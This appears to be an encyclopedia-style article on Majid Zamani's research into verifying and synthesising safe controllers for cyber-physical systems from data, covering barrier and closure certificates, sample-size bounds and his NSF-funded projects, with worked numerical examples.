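Zamani's earlier methods start from equations that model a machine, and companies often don't have them. In CU Boulder's *Zamani CAREER award to bridge the gap between industry and academia*, he said that companies he approaches tell him, "no, we don't have a model. We have the actual car or its simulator". A machine can have thousands of components and hundreds of interacting programs, so an accurate model is very hard to build. Zamani said that even a finished model would be too complex to work with. As a result, he said, "People in industry are not using the techniques we've been developing in academia."

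Companies do have data, since cheap sensors can record how a car behaves while a person drives it. Zamani's CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (no. 2145184, June 2022 to May 2027) pays for research on proofs that start from such data. In the project summary, *A Data-Driven Approach for Verification and Control of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zamani proposed to verify or synthesise control software directly from recorded behaviour, without a model. He planned to release the methods as open-source software and to try them on artificial pancreas systems, which dose insulin automatically, and on a team of scale-model autonomous vehicles.

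### Barrier certificates

The project relies on barrier certificates, which prove safety without a grid of states. Take a system with one variable that follows the rule

x⁺ = 0.9x

where x⁺ is the state one step after x. It starts somewhere in |x| ≤ 1 and must never reach |x| ≥ 2. Let B(x) = x², and choose 2 as the level that B must not cross. The proof needs three checks:

- At every starting state, B is at most 1, which is below the level.
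- At every unsafe state, B is at least 4, which is above it.
- If B(x) ≤ 2, then B(x⁺) = 0.81x² ≤ 1.62, so no step crosses the level.

The state therefore stays within |x| ≤ √2 (about 1.41) forever. In a system with many variables, a computer searches for the coefficients of a suitable polynomial B. If it finds none, the system may still be safe, because a more complicated B might work. To design a controller, it is enough to find one input at each state that keeps B below the level. The controller then applies that input.

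Only the last check involves the system's equation, so that is where an engineer without a model needs data.

### From infinitely many conditions to a sample

Suppose the engineer doesn't know the rule but can put the system in any state x and measure x⁺. The search for B is then a robust convex program:

minimise μ, subject to h(x, d) ≤ μ for every state x

The variable d is the list of B's coefficients, and h(x, d) is positive if the condition fails at x and negative if it holds with a margin. If the smallest possible μ is zero or less, the condition holds everywhere. Nobody can solve this program directly, because it has infinitely many inequalities that each depend on the unknown rule. A scenario program keeps only the inequalities at N sampled states, where measurements supply x⁺. This leaves an ordinary linear program that a computer can solve.

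Zamani took this approach before the CAREER award began, in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021), written with Salamati, Lavaei and others. The systems were random as well as unknown, so the certificate bounded the probability of an accident, and the sampling determined how much confidence to place in that bound. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) applies the same idea to a room whose temperature follows an unknown nonlinear rule.

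How many samples are enough? Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey that Zamani co-wrote, give a standard answer for states drawn independently at random:

N ≥ (2/ε₁)(ln(1/ε₂) + v + 1)

where v is the number of coefficients in d. With confidence of at least 1 − ε₂, the condition then fails on at most a share ε₁ of the states, as measured by the distribution that the samples came from.

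With three coefficients and both ε₁ and ε₂ at 1%, the engineer needs 1,722 samples. Raising the confidence by cutting ε₂ from 1% to one in ten billion increases that number only to 5,406. Cutting ε₁ from 1% to 0.1% instead increases it to 17,211, and no finite number of samples brings ε₁ to zero.

The confidence level allows for an unlucky draw of samples. The share ε₁ is harder to interpret because it can be much smaller than the probability of an accident. Suppose the system follows x⁺ = 0.9x except between 0.49 and 0.51, where it jumps to 3. That stretch makes up 0.7% of the interval |x| ≤ √2, so a guarantee with ε₁ = 1% allows it. But a trajectory passes through many states, and about 10% of the starting states lead to the jump. Samari and colleagues cite the possibility of rare but critical violations as a reason to seek stronger guarantees.

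### Filling the gaps between samples

One way to get a stronger guarantee is to assume a limit on how fast the condition can change from one state to the next, known as a Lipschitz bound. In the example, B(x⁺) − 2 has to be at most zero throughout |x| ≤ √2. Its largest value is −0.38, at the two ends, so the margin is at least 0.38 everywhere. Its slope is at most 2.29. A sample with a margin of 0.38 therefore settles the matter for every state within 0.38/2.29 ≈ 0.166 on either side. The interval is 2.83 long, so nine evenly spaced samples cover it. (Nine is cautious. The margins at the samples are larger than 0.38, and an engineer who used the measured values could manage with three.)

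In general, the proof goes through if

μ* + Lρ ≤ 0

where μ* is the solution of the scenario program, L is the bound on the slope and ρ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample. If the system itself isn't random, this guarantee covers every state and needs no confidence level. With randomly placed samples, a confidence level comes back in, because the samples might leave a large gap, but there is still no share of states on which the condition may fail.

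The drawback is that the number of experiments grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nine samples per axis in six dimensions makes 9⁶ = 531,441 samples, and each requires putting the system into a prescribed state and measuring what it does next. In his project summary, Zamani names this growth, the sample complexity, as a central problem. He proposed adaptive sampling and, as in his compositional work, splitting a large system into parts. With six one-variable parts that each respond to two neighbours, 6 × 9³ = 4,374 samples would be enough.

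The engineer still has to assume the bound on the slope, because samples can miss a jump. In the system with the hidden jump, none of the nine samples falls between 0.49 and 0.51, so all nine measurements would look perfect and the conclusion would be false. An estimate of the slope based on those samples can miss the jump too. The argument also holds only if the engineer can measure the whole state accurately and the system later behaves as it did during the experiments.

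### Which guarantee suits which data?

Samari and colleagues group the field's guarantees by whether they are statistical, rely on Lipschitz bounds, or use known structure. Knowing the structure can mean that far less data is needed. If the engineer knows that the example has the form x⁺ = ax, a single exact measurement, such as a step from 1 to 0.9, is enough to determine that a = 0.9.

The same idea works for any linear system

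x⁺ = Ax + Bu

where u is the input and the matrices A and B are unknown. (This B has nothing to do with the barrier.) With n state variables and m inputs, one continuous recording is enough if its states and inputs vary in n + m independent directions. For six variables and two inputs, that can take as few as eight steps. The recording then replaces the equations in the search for a certificate or a symbolic model. Noisy measurements need extra allowances, and the engineer has to know the form of the equations beforehand. A proof that assumes a linear car says little about a car whose tyres respond nonlinearly.

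Another useful structure is monotonicity. In a monotone system, a trajectory that starts above another stays above it, so measurements at the extremes bound what happens in between. Some transport networks and chemical reactions behave this way.

The statistical and Lipschitz methods generally need many separate runs, so Samari and colleagues consider them suited mainly to simulators. A recording of someone driving a car is one long run in which each measurement depends on the one before. Methods that use structure can work with such a recording, but they require some of the knowledge about the equations that Zamani said companies lacked. His approach therefore fits a company with a good simulator better than one that has only driving logs.

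Symbolic models can also come from data, as Zamani (2024) discusses in *Data-Driven Controller Synthesis via Finite Abstractions*, a poster on the CAREER project.

### Closure certificates

A barrier certificate can prove that a system never enters a region, but many requirements concern how often it visits one. Suppose the example must visit the region 0.5 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 only finitely many times. The barrier B(x) = x² can't prove this, because a system that never moves, x⁺ = x, passes the same three checks and can stay in the region forever.

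The project summary proposed to break complex requirements into simpler tasks and find a barrier for each. That can be too conservative, because a barrier certificate considers only individual states and their immediate successors. Zamani, his Boulder colleague Ashutosh Trivedi and Vishnu Murali therefore introduced closure certificates, which assign a number T(x, y) to each pair of states. The certificate has to satisfy two rules:

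T(x, x⁺) ≥ 0

if T(x⁺, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0

The first rule covers single steps, and the second extends the result backwards one step at a time. Together they make T(x, y) non-negative whenever the system can get from x to y, however long it takes. The system is therefore safe if T(x, y) is negative whenever x is a starting state and y is unsafe.

A third rule limits the number of visits. Each time the system returns to the region, T(x₀, y) must fall by at least some fixed δ, where x₀ is the starting state and y is the state at that visit. Since T can't be negative for a state that the system reaches, the visits must end. In the example, let T(x, y) = |y| if |y| ≤ 0.9|x|, and −1 otherwise. At the first visit after the start, T(x₀, y) is at most 0.9. It falls by at least 0.05 from one visit to the next and is never below 0.5 inside the region. The certificate therefore proves that there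 are at most nine visits after the start, although the true maximum is six.

Engineers can also use this to check other requirements in temporal logic. They build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the behaviours that break a requirement, and run it alongside the system. If a certificate shows that the automaton visits its designated state only finitely many times, the automaton never accepts, so the system never breaks the requirement.

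In *Control Closure Certificates*, Murali, Oumer and Zamani (2025) moved from verification to synthesis, so that the computer searches for the certificate and the controller together. Earlier methods combined a barrier certificate with a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every visit to the region. One ranking function for the whole region may be hard to find, but using a separate one for each part is risky if the proof considers only single steps. For example, a machine that alternates between states a and b never stops, even though neither its steps from a to b nor its steps from b to a can follow one another for ever. Closure certificates avoid this mistake because they cover pairs of states any number of steps apart, including the path from a back to a.

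Murali and colleagues used a model of an overhead power line swinging in the wind as their test case. The controller had to bring the line within set bounds and eventually keep it there. They found certificates made of cubic polynomials, but could not search above degree four because the computer ran out of memory.

Memory is a problem because a certificate on pairs has twice as many variables as the system. If the system has three variables, the certificate has six, and a polynomial in six variables has 210 coefficients at degree four and 462 at degree five. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, replaced the single polynomial with a sequence of simpler ones. The first covers journeys of one step, the next covers two steps, and so on, until the last covers all longer journeys.

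They tried this on a predator-prey model with three variables, where they wanted to prove that the populations enter a certain region only finitely often. The search for a single polynomial, up to degree five, failed after 492 seconds. The search for a sequence of three polynomials of degree four succeeded in 133 seconds. In a second example, a model of two cooled rooms, the single-polynomial search failed after 52 seconds, while the new method took 33 seconds.

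Both searches used the models' equations. Oumer and colleagues also gave a scenario program for unknown systems, with a proof based on a Lipschitz bound, but did not test it in their two case studies. A certificate that covers pairs requires no more experiments, since the engineer can reuse the same measurements, but it makes the scenario program larger. With nine samples per axis, a system with three variables needs 729 measurements, which form 531,441 pairs.

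*Neural Closure Certificates* (Nadali, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network as T. The method works from samples and doesn't require the system to follow polynomial equations. The computer trains the network until it satisfies every condition at the sampled states. It also checks that a Lipschitz bound extends the result to the states in between. The proof depends on these checks, not on how the training found the network. If the training fails, the engineer can try another network, but the failure doesn't show whether the system meets its requirement. Iraji, Galarza-Jimenez and Zamani (2025) returned to the data-driven problem in *Data-Driven Verification of Dynamical Systems via Closure Certificates*.

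The papers by Murali and Oumer credit the CAREER award, but their examples are computer models and do not include the artificial pancreas systems or scale-model vehicles from the plan.

### Privacy, new vehicles and limited bandwidth

Zamani also led three projects that the National Science Foundation funded in 2020, according to CU Boulder's *NSF grants aim to improve security and safety of autonomous cars*. One, a $387,640 project with Trivedi, was about controllers that protect privacy as well as safety. Someone who intercepts a car's sensor readings might work out where its owner has been. A secret is opaque if every trip that involves it looks the same to the observer as some other trip that doesn't. The researchers wanted to build opacity into the controller from the start, so that engineers would not have to add security to a finished design.

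The largest of the three, at $1.2 million, studied how to transfer a controller to a new vehicle or environment without losing its safety guarantee. Zamani's example was an autopilot that has to work on warm, calm days in Arizona and in the snow in Michigan. He worked with the aerospace engineers Morteza Lahijanian and Eric Frew, and they planned tests on underwater and aerial vehicles. They used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from samples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The project ran from January 2021 to December 2024, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems.

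In the remaining project, which he led alone with $379,327 in funding, Zamani studied how little data a controller can receive and still keep a vehicle safe. In the system x⁺ = 2x + u, any uncertainty about x doubles at every step. One bit of information can halve it, so the controller needs at least one bit per step on average to stop the uncertainty from growing. Zamani aimed to find these minimum rates for more realistic systems, such as cars that share limited bandwidth to communicate with cloud servers.

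In 2022 his team joined a five-year transport project led by the University of California, Santa Cruz, with a $5.8 million grant. CU Boulder reported that the partners wanted to design the algorithms of cars and aircraft together with their hardware, partly to reduce the vehicles' carbon footprint. Zamani's team leads the work on automatic controller synthesis. He said its tools would account for the limits of real computers, including rounded numbers, irregular sampling times, scarce memory and the time each calculation takes.

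ML Anthology's *Zamani, Majid* also lists work with Marco Caccamo and others on supervising AI-based controllers that nobody has verified.
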